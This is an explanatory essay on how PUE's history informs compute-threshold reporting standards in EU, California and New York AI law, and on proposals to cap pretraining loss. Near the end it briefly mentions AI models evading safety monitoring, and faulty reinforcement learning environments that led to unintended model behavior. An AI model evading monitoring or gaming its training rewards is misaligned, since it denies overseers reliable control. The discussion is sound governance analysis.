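# What the history of data center efficiency metrics teaches about designing compute reporting standards

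## What PUE and training compute measure, and where the law uses them

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the total energy a data center takes in divided by the energy that reaches its servers and other IT equipment. A higher PUE means that a larger share of the energy goes to things other than computing, such as cooling, lighting and keeping the power supply steady and at the right voltage. Engineers proposed PUE in 2006, the industry adopted it within a few years, and some governments later wrote it into law.

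Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Since 2023, governments in the United States and the European Union have used it to decide which models need closer oversight. Companies calculate both PUE and training compute themselves, and both depend on a decision about what to count. PUE has a much longer record, so people designing compute reporting standards can learn from it how such decisions tend to turn out.

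### How PUE works

The formula is a single division:

PUE = total energy used by the data center ÷ energy used by its IT equipment

Suppose a data center takes in 12 megawatt-hours (MWh) in a day, and 10 MWh of that reaches its servers, storage and network devices. Its PUE is 12 ÷ 10 = 1.2. The other 2 MWh is overhead, mostly cooling and power conversion losses. A lower PUE is better, although the word "effectiveness" suggests the opposite. A site with no overhead would have a PUE of 1.0, and there is no upper limit.

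The Green Grid, the industry consortium that promoted PUE, published the standard early account of the metric in its 2007 white paper, *TGG Data Center Power Efficiency Metrics PUE and DCiE*. The paper defines PUE using power, measured at one moment, whereas later practice uses energy, measured over a period. It also shows how to use the ratio as a multiplier. A data center with a PUE of 3.0 draws 1,500 watts from the grid to run a server that needs 500 watts.

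The same paper splits PUE into parts. The cooling load factor is the power used for cooling divided by the power used by IT equipment, and the power load factor does the same for losses in switchgear, backup supplies and distribution units. PUE is the sum of the two factors plus 1.0, which represents the IT equipment itself. If the example site spends 1.6 MWh on cooling and 0.4 MWh on power losses, its PUE is 0.16 + 0.04 + 1.0, which again gives 1.2. An operator can see from this to look for savings in cooling.

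To calculate PUE, an operator has to sort equipment into two groups. The Green Grid counted servers, storage and network equipment as IT equipment, along with the monitors and workstations that staff use to control the data center. The total also includes chillers, pumps, air conditioning, batteries, generators and lighting. If the data center shares a building with offices, the operator has to subtract what the offices use, which may have to be estimated. In 2007, some new cooling systems put pumps and blowers inside the IT equipment, and The Green Grid conceded that these designs blurred the line between the two groups.

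### Where PUE came from

Christian Belady, then an engineer at Hewlett-Packard, first presented PUE at an Uptime Institute symposium in April 2006. There, he and another Hewlett-Packard manager also met with two people from the chipmaker AMD who wanted to discuss starting a consortium on energy use. That conversation led to the Green Grid. Later in 2006, Belady and a colleague, Chris Malone, published the metric in a paper for the Digital Power Forum, an engineering conference. Ohara's *Christian Belady's history of PUE* reproduces Belady's account of the period.

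The Green Grid consortium formally launched in February 2007. DatacenterDynamics reported that its board had seats for AMD, APC, Dell, HP, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Rackable Systems, SprayCool, Sun Microsystems and VMware. Most of these companies sold chips, servers, software, power equipment or cooling systems to data centers, so the first widely used definition of PUE came from the industry's suppliers rather than a regulator. One of the three white papers the group released at launch described PUE and its reciprocal, a metric called data center efficiency.

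The second metric did badly. The Green Grid blamed a misunderstanding about what data center efficiency really meant, and in its revised paper later in 2007 it renamed the metric data center infrastructure efficiency, or DCiE:

DCiE = IT equipment power ÷ total facility power × 100%

The example site has a DCiE of 10 ÷ 12, or about 83%. This gives the same information as a PUE of 1.2 and is arguably easier to read, since a higher percentage is better. Despite the new name, the world settled on PUE and "no one really talks about DCiE", according to Mission Critical's *PUE’s Shortcomings*.

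In 2007, nobody knew what a normal PUE was. The Green Grid thought that many data centers might be at 3.0 or worse and that good design could reach 1.6. It cited Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory measurements of 22 data centers, which ranged from 1.3 to 3.0, but said no comprehensive data existed. It also acknowledged that the measurement points "may not be clearly defined". It still advised owners to start measuring and to share their results so that they could compare themselves with the rest of the industry. Owners therefore began comparing their numbers before the industry had agreed on exactly how to measure PUE.

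### What training compute measures

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Training means repeatedly running data through the model and adjusting its parameters, a very large set of numbers, until the model does its task well. The arithmetic is usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps such as an addition or a multiplication on numbers with a fractional part.

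FLOP, a count of operations, is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, a measure of a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with Nvidia's A100, which can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second. One A100 running at that speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. By the same arithmetic, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 1,000 A100s a year, and a run of 10^26 would take about 10,000. Real training runs need more chips because they never keep them at full speed.

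Regulators want to find the models that could cause serious harm, but harm is hard to measure in advance, so they use training compute as a proxy. In a paper written at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization in Oxford, Heim and Koessler argue that compute is the best first filter available, largely because it can be known early. Developers can estimate it before training starts, because they have to plan the hardware, and can calculate it before releasing the model. They can't test what a model can do until it exists, or count its users until after release.

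Training compute is also a practical measure because it tracks cost. Chips and electricity are expensive, and spending on them rises in proportion to the number of operations, so a high threshold covers companies that can afford the extra paperwork and exempts small developers and most academic groups. Compute is also linked to risk, since researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and how well it performs.

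Heim and Koessler accept that training compute is only loosely linked to risk. Some high-compute models are harmless, some low-compute models are dangerous, and better training methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. They conclude that crossing a threshold should bring a model to a regulator's attention, and that other evidence, such as tests of the model's abilities, should generally decide which safety measures it needs.

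### The compute thresholds in law

Four thresholds matter most today, two in the EU and one each in California and New York. An earlier threshold, in a US executive order, no longer applies.

| Rule | Threshold | What it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines under the AI Act | 10^23 FLOP | The Commission treats the model as general-purpose: technical documentation, a copyright policy, a public summary of training content | In use |
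| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk: notification, model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Transparency reports and incident reports; safety frameworks from larger companies | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Largely the same as California, with faster incident reports | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
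| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Notice to the government, results of safety testing, security measures for the model | Revoked in January 2025 |

The two EU numbers have different legal weight. The 10^25 figure is in the AI Act itself. The 10^23 figure comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which do not bind companies but set out how the Commission will enforce the Act. The Commission chose 10^23 because it is roughly the amount of compute developers use to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data. This threshold applies only to models that can generate text, speech, images from text or video from text.

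Even then, the result is only an indication. A model that used 10^24 FLOP to learn to transcribe speech passes both tests, yet the Commission would not call it general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. A model that fails the compute test can still count as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile. The 10^25 threshold also allows exceptions in both directions, since providers can contest the classification and the Commission can designate a model that used less compute.

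California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has a firmer definition. The full text, in AGORA's database entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that the developer makes. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model on which it intends to use that much compute.

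All frontier developers in California must publish a transparency report when they release a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, counting affiliates, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

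New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and an amendment in March 2026 replaced its text. The final version, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word, including the 10^26 figure and the list of what to count. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the act also adopts the $500 million revenue test in place of one based on compute spending. New York sets a stricter deadline of 72 hours for reporting a critical safety incident, and it requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's financial regulator.

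Congress could still override both state laws. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a March summary by the law firm Cooley, notes that the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws.

Both states use the compute figure to decide who has duties, but neither requires transparency reports to include it. The required items include the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses.

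The main dates for PUE and for the compute rules are these:

- April 2006: Belady presents PUE in public.
- July 2006: AMD, HP, Sun and IBM announce that they intend to form the Green Grid, according to ACHR News' *Alliance Seeks to Reduce Data Center Power and Cooling Demand* (2006).
- February 2007: The Green Grid launches and publishes its first paper on PUE.
- January 2010: US agencies and industry groups agree on PUE as their preferred metric, in guiding principles that Energy Star, the government's efficiency label, later published.
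- June 2010: The US Environmental Protection Agency makes PUE the basis of the Energy Star label for data centers.
- February 2011: A task force from the United States, Europe and Japan issues a joint statement on measuring PUE, one of the steps in JEITA's *Harmonizing Global Metrics for Data Center Energy Efficiency* (2014).
- 2016: PUE becomes an international standard.
- 2023: Germany passes a law that sets maximum PUE values for data centers.
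- October 2023: US Executive Order 14110 introduces the threshold of 10^26 operations.
- August 2024: The EU AI Act enters into force.
- 2024: Data center operators in the EU begin reporting their energy use to a European database.
- January 2025: President Trump revokes the executive order.
- August 2025: The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models start to apply.
- September 2025: California enacts SB 53.
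- January 2026: SB 53 takes effect.
- March 2026: New York finalizes the RAISE Act.

### How far the two numbers are alike

Data center operators calculate PUE from their own meter readings, and AI developers calculate training compute from their own logs and plans. Both figures are simple, which was part of their appeal. The Commission describes training compute as "reasonably straightforward for providers to estimate", and much the same was true of PUE.

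PUE and training compute also depend on the boundary between what a company counts and what it leaves out. Google's *Helping businesses save energy in the cloud* gives a fleet average PUE of 1.10 and says the company could claim 1.06 with narrower boundaries. The apparent overhead would fall from 10% to 6% of IT energy without any change to the machines. For compute, the AI Act's description of cumulative training compute includes the work of generating synthetic data (training data that an AI model produces), while the California and New York definitions do not mention it.

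In the slides *Thoughts on Server Metrics*, Belady (2006) examined a proposal to score only the first stage of a server's power supply. In a typical large server, that stage was 83% efficient and the next was 81% efficient, so about 67% of the power got through both. A manufacturer could raise the first stage's efficiency to 95%, but one way of doing so would cut the second stage's to 70%, and only about 66% of the power would get through. The score would rise by 12 points while the server wasted slightly more power. Belady labeled the outcomes as exaggerated to provoke discussion, but the arithmetic is sound, and the same thing can happen with any metric that covers only one part of a larger system.

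The comparison is limited partly because PUE is a ratio and training compute is a total. An operator can lower a ratio by changing either its numerator or its denominator. If the example site reclassifies 0.5 MWh of fans as IT equipment, its total stays at 12 MWh but its PUE drops from 1.2 to about 1.14. Reclassifying an item lowers a total only if the item is no longer counted. A developer with a run of 1.04 × 10^26 operations would have to leave out about 4% of them to get under the American threshold. Designers of compute rules therefore have more reason to worry about omissions than about relabeling within the count.

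PUE and training compute also differ in when they can be measured. A data center keeps running, so an operator who doubts last year's PUE can measure again, and an inspector can fit a meter. After a training run ends, only records of it remain, and before it starts there is only a plan. The American state laws rely on that plan when they cover developers who intend to pass the threshold. California and New York also count later fine-tuning, so a model can pass the threshold months after the main run.

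PUE and training compute differ most in the consequences of a bad number. For most of PUE's history, a poor score hurt an operator's reputation and perhaps drove away some customers, and some places attached legal duties to it only later. A high compute figure brings legal duties directly. In New York, a large developer that fails to publish a required document can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The incentives to understate the two numbers also differ. Even a reduction of 0.01 in PUE helps with marketing, so every operator has some reason to shave the number. Under the state laws, trimming a few percent off a compute figure gains nothing for a developer at 10^24 or 10^27 operations, but it could let one just above 10^26 escape the duties altogether.

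## Deciding what the number is for

The Green Grid described PUE as a "self-help" metric. An owner would measure one facility, change something, and measure again to see whether the change had worked. For some years the group advised against comparing different sites' published PUEs, because differences in climate, design and measurement can affect PUE more than how well a site is run. But in its 2007 paper the group had also encouraged owners to see how they stood against the rest of the industry, and the industry was much more interested in that comparison than in self-help.

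Malcolm Howe, a partner at the engineering firm Cundall, told DatacenterDynamics that PUE "was always an improvement metric" but that operators seized on it as a marketing tool. Customers accepted this use and began to set minimum PUE standards in their requests for proposals. Gérard Thibault of Kao Data, a data center operator, said in the same article that customers also use PUE to judge whether they are paying a fair price for energy and how sustainable a supplier is.

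Competition over PUE probably helped lower the industry average. The Uptime Institute, which advises and certifies data centers, put that average at around 2.5 in 2007 and around 1.5 by the time of the article. But a customer who chooses a supplier by PUE needs it to rank sites correctly, and it often can't. The Boden Type data center, an EU-funded project, recorded a PUE of 1.018 in northern Sweden, where the outside air is cold for much of the year. An equally careful operator in Singapore's heat would struggle to match that figure.

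### Less energy, worse score

PUE can also mislead when nothing changes except that a site gets more efficient. Virtualization is software that lets one physical server do the work of several. Suppose an operator uses it to do the same work on fewer machines:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IT equipment | 1,000 kW | 600 kW |
| Overhead | 500 kW | 420 kW |
| Total | 1,500 kW | 1,020 kW |
| PUE | 1.5 | 1.7 |

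The site now draws 32% less power for the same work, but its PUE is worse. IT load fell by 40% and overhead by only 16%, because much of the overhead doesn't depend on how busy the servers are. Transformers and backup power supplies lose some power whenever they are on, and older cooling fans run at a single speed.

The numbers in the table fit a site with 300 kW of fixed overhead, plus 0.2 kW for every kilowatt of IT load. For such a site:

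PUE = 1.2 + (300 ÷ IT load in kW)

The second term grows as the IT load shrinks, so reducing the servers' power use raises PUE unless the operator also cuts the fixed overhead. Conversely, if the operator had added 500 kW of servers that did nothing useful, the total would have risen to 2,100 kW and PUE would have improved to 1.4.

An engineer who made the change would know why the score went up. A customer comparing 1.7 with a competitor's 1.5 would not.

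Cooling fans inside servers cause the same problem. Howe estimates that server and power supply fans use up to 10% of the power that reaches a conventional air-cooled rack, and all of it counts as IT energy. Direct liquid cooling, which carries heat away from the chips in a fluid, makes these fans unnecessary. Suppose a site uses 12 MWh a day, of which 10 MWh goes to IT equipment, including 1 MWh for fans. If removing the fans were the only change, total energy would fall to 11 MWh and IT energy to 9 MWh, so PUE would rise from 1.20 to 1.22. In practice, liquid cooling also reduces the building's own cooling load, so PUE may still fall overall, even though the saving on fans raises it.

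### What PUE leaves out, and why nothing replaced it

To fix the fan problem, Michael Patterson of Intel and a working group on supercomputer efficiency proposed dividing the energy delivered to IT equipment by the energy that reaches the electronics inside. They called the result ITUE. Multiplying ITUE by PUE gives total-power usage effectiveness, or TUE. With the fans, the example site has an ITUE of 10 ÷ 9 and a TUE of 1.33. Removing the fans improves its TUE to 1.22, even though its PUE gets worse.

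TUE is only slightly harder to calculate than PUE, but it spread slowly. According to DatacenterDynamics, calculating it requires knowledge of the hardware in the racks, and many operators rent space to customers who own that hardware. These operators can meter the power going into a customer's rack without knowing how the hardware uses it.

Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the water a site uses in a year, in liters, divided by its IT energy in kilowatt-hours. Carbon usage effectiveness (CUE) is the site's carbon dioxide emissions divided by its IT energy. These metrics matter because a site with a low PUE can still use a lot of water or emit a lot of carbon. Evaporative cooling uses little electricity, so it can improve PUE while straining the local water supply. PUE also doesn't reflect the source of the electricity, so a site with a PUE of 1.1 may run on coal or hydropower.

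WUE and CUE have the same denominator as PUE, however, so they share its weakness. If all of a site's electricity comes from a grid that emits 0.4 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, its CUE is 0.4 times its PUE. In the virtualization example, CUE would rise from 0.60 to 0.68 even though the site's emissions fell by a third.

PUE's most serious omission is that it doesn't measure useful work. Rodriguez's *Dial It In*, an article on the chipmaker Nvidia's blog, compares PUE to measuring how much gas an engine burns without checking how far the car has gone. Nvidia has an interest here, since it sells processors that do more work per unit of energy. But the criticism is fair, because a data center full of idle servers can have an excellent PUE.

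The Green Grid proposed a metric for this, data center energy productivity, which is useful work divided by total energy. To add up different kinds of work, someone has to choose how much weight to give each kind, which energy meters can't determine. Suppose two sites each use 12 MWh a day. One handles 10 million web searches and 1,000 engineering simulations, and the other handles 4 million searches and 3,000 simulations. If a simulation counts as 1,000 searches, the first site is more productive, by 11 million units to 7 million. If it counts as 10,000 searches, the second site is more productive, by 34 million to 20 million.

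Narrower metrics avoid some of the problem. Jonathan Koomey, a researcher on computer efficiency, suggested to Rodriguez that tokens per joule could be one of a set of benchmarks for AI. Tokens are the words or pieces of words a language model reads and writes. Tokens per joule would still need agreed test procedures, because a token from a small model takes far less computation than one from a large model. The benchmarks would also need regular replacement. Rodriguez notes that one round of MLPerf, a widely used set of AI speed tests, added two generative models that had not existed five years earlier.

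Even Belady now thinks that PUE "has run its course". He told Rodriguez that PUE improved data centers when they were bad, and that the "holy grail" is a performance metric, probably a separate one for each type of workload. Thibault thought PUE would remain the best option until operators and customers shared much more data. Both views can be right. PUE survived because any operator with two meters could calculate it, while metrics that measured something more useful needed information that operators did not have or could not agree on.

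### The case for compute as a first filter

Rodriguez also dismisses floating-point operations as a measure of useful work, because users care about results rather than steps of arithmetic. Training compute counts those same steps, and AI laws use it as a proxy for something even harder to define than useful work.

Heim and Koessler connect compute to risk in three steps. More compute generally means lower loss, a measure of a model's prediction errors, and lower loss tends to go with greater capability. A more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it or if it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Its failures also do more damage because more people will rely on it. Each step is weaker than the one before, so compute tracks capability better than it tracks risk.

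They also argue that compute is hard to game. To report less compute, a developer has to do less training, which for a given method produces a weaker and usually less risky model. PUE was easier to game, since an operator could improve it by running useless servers.

Heim and Koessler considered several alternatives, including estimates of risk, tests of capability and "effective compute", which adjusts the count for better algorithms. These all track danger more closely but are much harder to measure, especially early. Heim and Koessler want thresholds to bring models to regulators' attention and to make companies spend enough on understanding the risks. A threshold can also trigger precautions, as long as the developer can drop them later if they prove unnecessary.

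The laws only partly follow this advice. The EU allows exceptions to its 10^25 threshold, but the California and New York acts exclude any model below 10^26 operations, however capable it is.

The two errors a filter can make are not equally serious. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, later tests can clear it, and the developer has lost some time and money. If a dangerous model stays below the threshold, nobody orders the later tests. The strength of the case for compute as a filter depends on how often dangerous models stay below the threshold.

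### Where the proxy weakens

Some models are missed because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same compute. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one public training recipe and one public data collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on different combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, better data helped as much as multiplying the compute by 12.0, and better models as much as multiplying it by 3.7. If the two gains multiply, developers in 2025 needed about one forty-fourth of the compute they would have needed in 2019 for the same results. Those runs were about ten million times smaller than the American threshold, so the exact factors may not apply to the largest models.

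Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has provided more direct evidence. It disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP in training (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). If Anthropic's count covers the same work as the state definitions, those definitions exclude some of the most capable models of the year.

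Heim and Koessler anticipated better algorithms. They argue that efficiency improves gradually, through general advances in technique rather than tricks to avoid the rules, and that regulators can move a threshold over time. This is a good answer if efficiency improves at a similar rate for everyone. It is weaker if the leading companies keep their best methods secret, because regulators then won't know how far to move the threshold until the models have been released.

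The research group Epoch AI raised a harder problem in a 2025 article written with contributors from a Google DeepMind policy newsletter. It argued that updating the threshold would be enough if efficiency were improving only in pre-training, the long first stage of training in which a model learns to predict text. This stage accounted for 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act, but developers now add more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and gets a reward when it succeeds. Much of this is "reasoning training", which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering.

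In Epoch AI's comparison of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 50% on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark. The reasoning model o1, at its high setting, scored 77% and 95%. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o and that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. It thinks the same amount of extra pre-training would hardly have changed the scores. Part of the gain also came from letting o1 think for longer during the test.

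Reinforcement learning raised the score of R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, from 10% to 71% on a 2024 mathematics competition. The 8,000 training steps used about a fifth as much compute as the pre-training of the base model.

A simple total counts all of these operations equally. One developer might use 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 0.5 × 10^25 for reasoning training, while another uses 1.1 × 10^26 for pre-training alone. Only the second would have a frontier model under the American definition, although the first would probably have the better model for mathematics and science.

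The change in method may already be visible in overall progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. Reasoning models appeared at roughly that time, although other things changed in the same period.

A regulator could give more weight to reinforcement learning than to pre-training, but Epoch AI says researchers have a poor understanding of what each kind of training contributes, let alone how they interact. A weighted compute total would have the same problem as measures of data center productivity, where the choice of weights could decide the ranking.

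Training compute also doesn't measure what happens after release. A model can perform better if its user pays for more computation while it works on an answer, or if a developer connects it to tools such as a web browser, even though its training compute stays the same. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's o3 did significantly better with tools than without them, and it also cites Claude Code, which turns Anthropic's general model into a much stronger programming assistant. Counting more training compute can't solve this, so regulators would have to test models with the tools and amounts of computation that people will use.

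After listing these problems, Epoch AI defends compute as a way to choose which models to examine, much as Heim and Koessler do. It points out that auditors can check the figure after training, and that the most capable models will probably keep coming from the companies that spend the most. It also suggests relying less on compute by adding broader tests and regulating whole organizations or particular uses of AI.

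### Pretraining loss as an alternative

In late 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed measuring the result of pre-training instead of the work that goes into it. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that AI developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to set shared safety standards. Perplexity comes from the loss on a test text that the model did not see in training:

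Loss for one token = −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

Perplexity = e^(average loss)

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower numbers are better. Better algorithms and better data also lower the loss, so it reflects improvements that a count of operations doesn't.

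Pachocki published loss figures for 13 OpenAI models, going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of text from the company's own code. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analyzed the figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times faster.

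The proposal went beyond publishing data. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as writing that new "transformative capabilities" should appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Developers would agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and would cross each limit only after reaching a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, linked the idea to the White House Accord, a set of voluntary safety commitments that AI companies had signed in September.

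On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as a limit. It does not account for reinforcement learning, developers can shift it, and capping it could push them towards riskier methods.

To show the effect of reinforcement learning, Kaplan compared loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Faisal gives the figures:

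| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

GPT-4o and o3 score 22 points apart but have almost the same loss. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic produced these scores for a competitor's models, so outsiders may want to reproduce them. However, the gap between GPT-4o and o1 agrees with what Epoch AI had found on separate tests. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but no upper bound.

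The two measures have since diverged in the opposite direction. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a December 5 research note in which METR points out that two capability indexes show no jump in 2026 to match the sudden fall in OpenAI's loss. METR's tentative explanation is that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long chains of reasoning, which can change benchmark scores independently of loss.

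Loss is also easy to change without changing what a model can do, most simply by changing how text is split into tokens. Suppose a model's losses on a passage add up to 900. If its software splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, the average loss per token is 0.90. If it splits the same passage into 1,300 shorter tokens and the total stays at 900, the average is 0.69, within Pachocki's range for new capabilities. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this distortion.

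Under a limit, developers would want their loss to look worse than it is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns Z a probability of zero, so the first Z in the test text makes its loss infinite, yet the model could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that, but subtler changes would be harder to judge, such as a training objective other than predicting the next token, or data that raises the loss in ways further training can't easily undo. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little more to bring out hidden abilities.

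According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, Kaplan thinks a developer could avoid a limit this way while giving up almost nothing. Compute is a better metric in this respect, because a developer who honestly reduces it gives up some capability.

According to the same report, Kaplan worries that a limit covering only pre-training would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce unintended behavior. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and says there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

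Larsen and colleagues accept most of these criticisms and still support a limit on loss. They expect inspectors to catch the worst gaming, and they see the omission of reinforcement learning as a reason to add other limits later. Each company now measures loss on its own data, but they think a third party could easily assemble a shared test text to fix this.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, suggests a more modest use, in which all the leading companies publish their loss, even if readers can at first compare only models from the same family. This is very close to the original advice on PUE. Even comparisons within a family may be unreliable, because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its published series may not correct for that. A common limit needs more than a trend within one company, because it requires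 a loss of 0.70 to mean the same thing at OpenAI and at Anthropic, which it currently does not.

Kaplan would track loss alongside a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade safety monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what regulators care about, but they are harder to measure, and a regulator can learn little from them about a model that does not exist yet. Compute therefore remains useful as an early trigger even if loss or capability tests turn out to be better for setting limits.

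### Writing the purpose into the standard

A compute reporting standard should say what its number is for and which comparisons it does not support. Suitable wording might be:

> Reported training compute identifies models that need closer review. Readers may compare it with the threshold in this standard, and with earlier figures that the same developer counted the same way. It does not rank models by capability or risk, and a figure below the threshold is not evidence that a model is safe.

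The restriction on ranking follows from cases like GPT-4o and o1, where a small increase in total compute came with a large gain in ability. The last clause deals with a more dangerous misreading, in which a developer just under 10^26 operations could present its exemption as a sign of low risk, much as data center operators presented a low PUE as proof of sustainability.

A warning will not be enough. The Green Grid's advice did little to stop people comparing sites by PUE, because customers needed to compare suppliers and PUE was the only number most suppliers could give them. The standard should therefore name a better source for each comparison it rules out. For the abilities of two models, the source would be results from the same tests run under the same conditions. For the risks of a finished product, it would be an evaluation that includes the product's tools and usual computing budget.

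The purpose also determines how good the number has to be. If compute only decides which models to examine, an error of 20% does not matter for a developer far above the threshold, and an early estimate is more useful than an exact figure that arrives after release. A cap on training would need a count that is accurate and comparable across companies, because each developer would want to know that its rivals stop at the same point. Before a legislature turns a reporting threshold into a cap, or a government department puts one in its contracts, it should have to show that the number is good enough for that use.

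## How data centers changed their PUE by moving the boundary

Even an owner who uses PUE only to track a single site has to decide what belongs in the total and what counts as IT equipment. *Matryoshka Dolls and Data Centers* (Reed, 2009) compared the problem to Russian nesting dolls, because the PUE depends on which layer the operator measures. Two months earlier, James Hamilton, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, had gone through the layers one at a time in *PUE and Total Power Usage Efficiency (tPUE)*, a post on the blog *Perspectives*.

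In some of Hamilton's cases, operators were trying to look good, while in others honest operators filled gaps in the definition in different ways. In the most awkward cases, making a site more efficient worsened its PUE.

### Where the supply begins

The Green Grid's 2007 paper defined total facility power as the power at the utility meter. But utilities deliver electricity at different voltages, so the meter's position relative to the transformers varies by site. Many smaller data centers receive 480 volts. Larger ones often receive about 13,200 volts, and a few take 115,000 volts and lower it themselves. Each transformer that lowers the voltage loses a little power. Hamilton noted that some published figures therefore included losses from two of these steps, some from one, and some from none.

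A site that draws 1,250 kW at 480 volts and delivers 1,000 kW to its servers has a PUE of 1.25. If each transformer wastes 1% of the power passing through it, the same site would report 1.26 with its meter at 13,200 volts and 1.28 with its meter at 115,000 volts. All three figures follow the definition, but metering at low voltage makes a site look slightly more efficient than it is.

Hamilton proposed that everyone measure power at around 13,200 volts, before the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), the batteries and electronics that keep servers running when the grid fails. A small site that receives 480 volts would look up the efficiency of the transformer outside and add the loss to its total. This makes the figures comparable, but the small site's total then includes an estimate as well as measurements.

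If a data center occupies part of the fifth floor of a ten-story office block, someone has to decide how much of the elevator's electricity to count as the data center's. The global task force on data center metrics, whose 2012 rules JEITA published, decided that metering this share wasn't worth the effort. It let operators exclude shared elevators, lobbies, kitchens and offices if they declared the exclusion, but they still had to count offices that only data center staff used. The EU's guidelines on training compute also exclude some activities from the count.

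Google chose a wide boundary, even though a narrower one would have given it a better PUE. According to Google's *Measuring to improve* (2012), the company's energy total included losses in transformers and cables, as well as the oil and gas that heated its offices.

### Cooling and batteries counted as IT equipment

Some data centers consist of containers that arrive with servers, cooling and power conversion already installed. Hamilton had seen suppliers treat the power connection to the container as the start of the IT equipment, so all the cooling and power conversion inside counted as IT load.

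Suppose a container takes in 1,200 kW, of which 1,000 kW reaches the servers, 150 kW runs the built-in cooling and 50 kW is lost in power conversion. Equipment outside the container uses another 60 kW. The site's PUE is 1,260 ÷ 1,000, or 1.26. The suppliers would count all 1,200 kW as IT load, which gives 1,260 ÷ 1,200, or 1.05. Hamilton thought the containers were quite efficient and that their makers had no need to game the metric.

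Operators can do the same with batteries. Malcolm Howe, the Cundall engineer, told DatacenterDynamics that many operators now put UPS units in the racks, the frames that hold the servers, and count the losses as IT power. He called this "creative accountancy". If a site has 1,000 kW of IT load and 200 kW of overhead, including 40 kW of UPS losses, counting those losses as IT power lowers its PUE from 1.20 to 1.15, even though the site still draws 1,200 kW.

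An operator can reasonably argue that a whole rack counts as IT equipment, since a customer may buy it from one vendor as a single product, much as people buy a laptop with its battery and fan inside. This makes it hard to prove that anyone meant to mislead. An outsider who sees only a PUE of 1.15 can't tell whether the operator installed better equipment or classified more of its existing equipment as IT.

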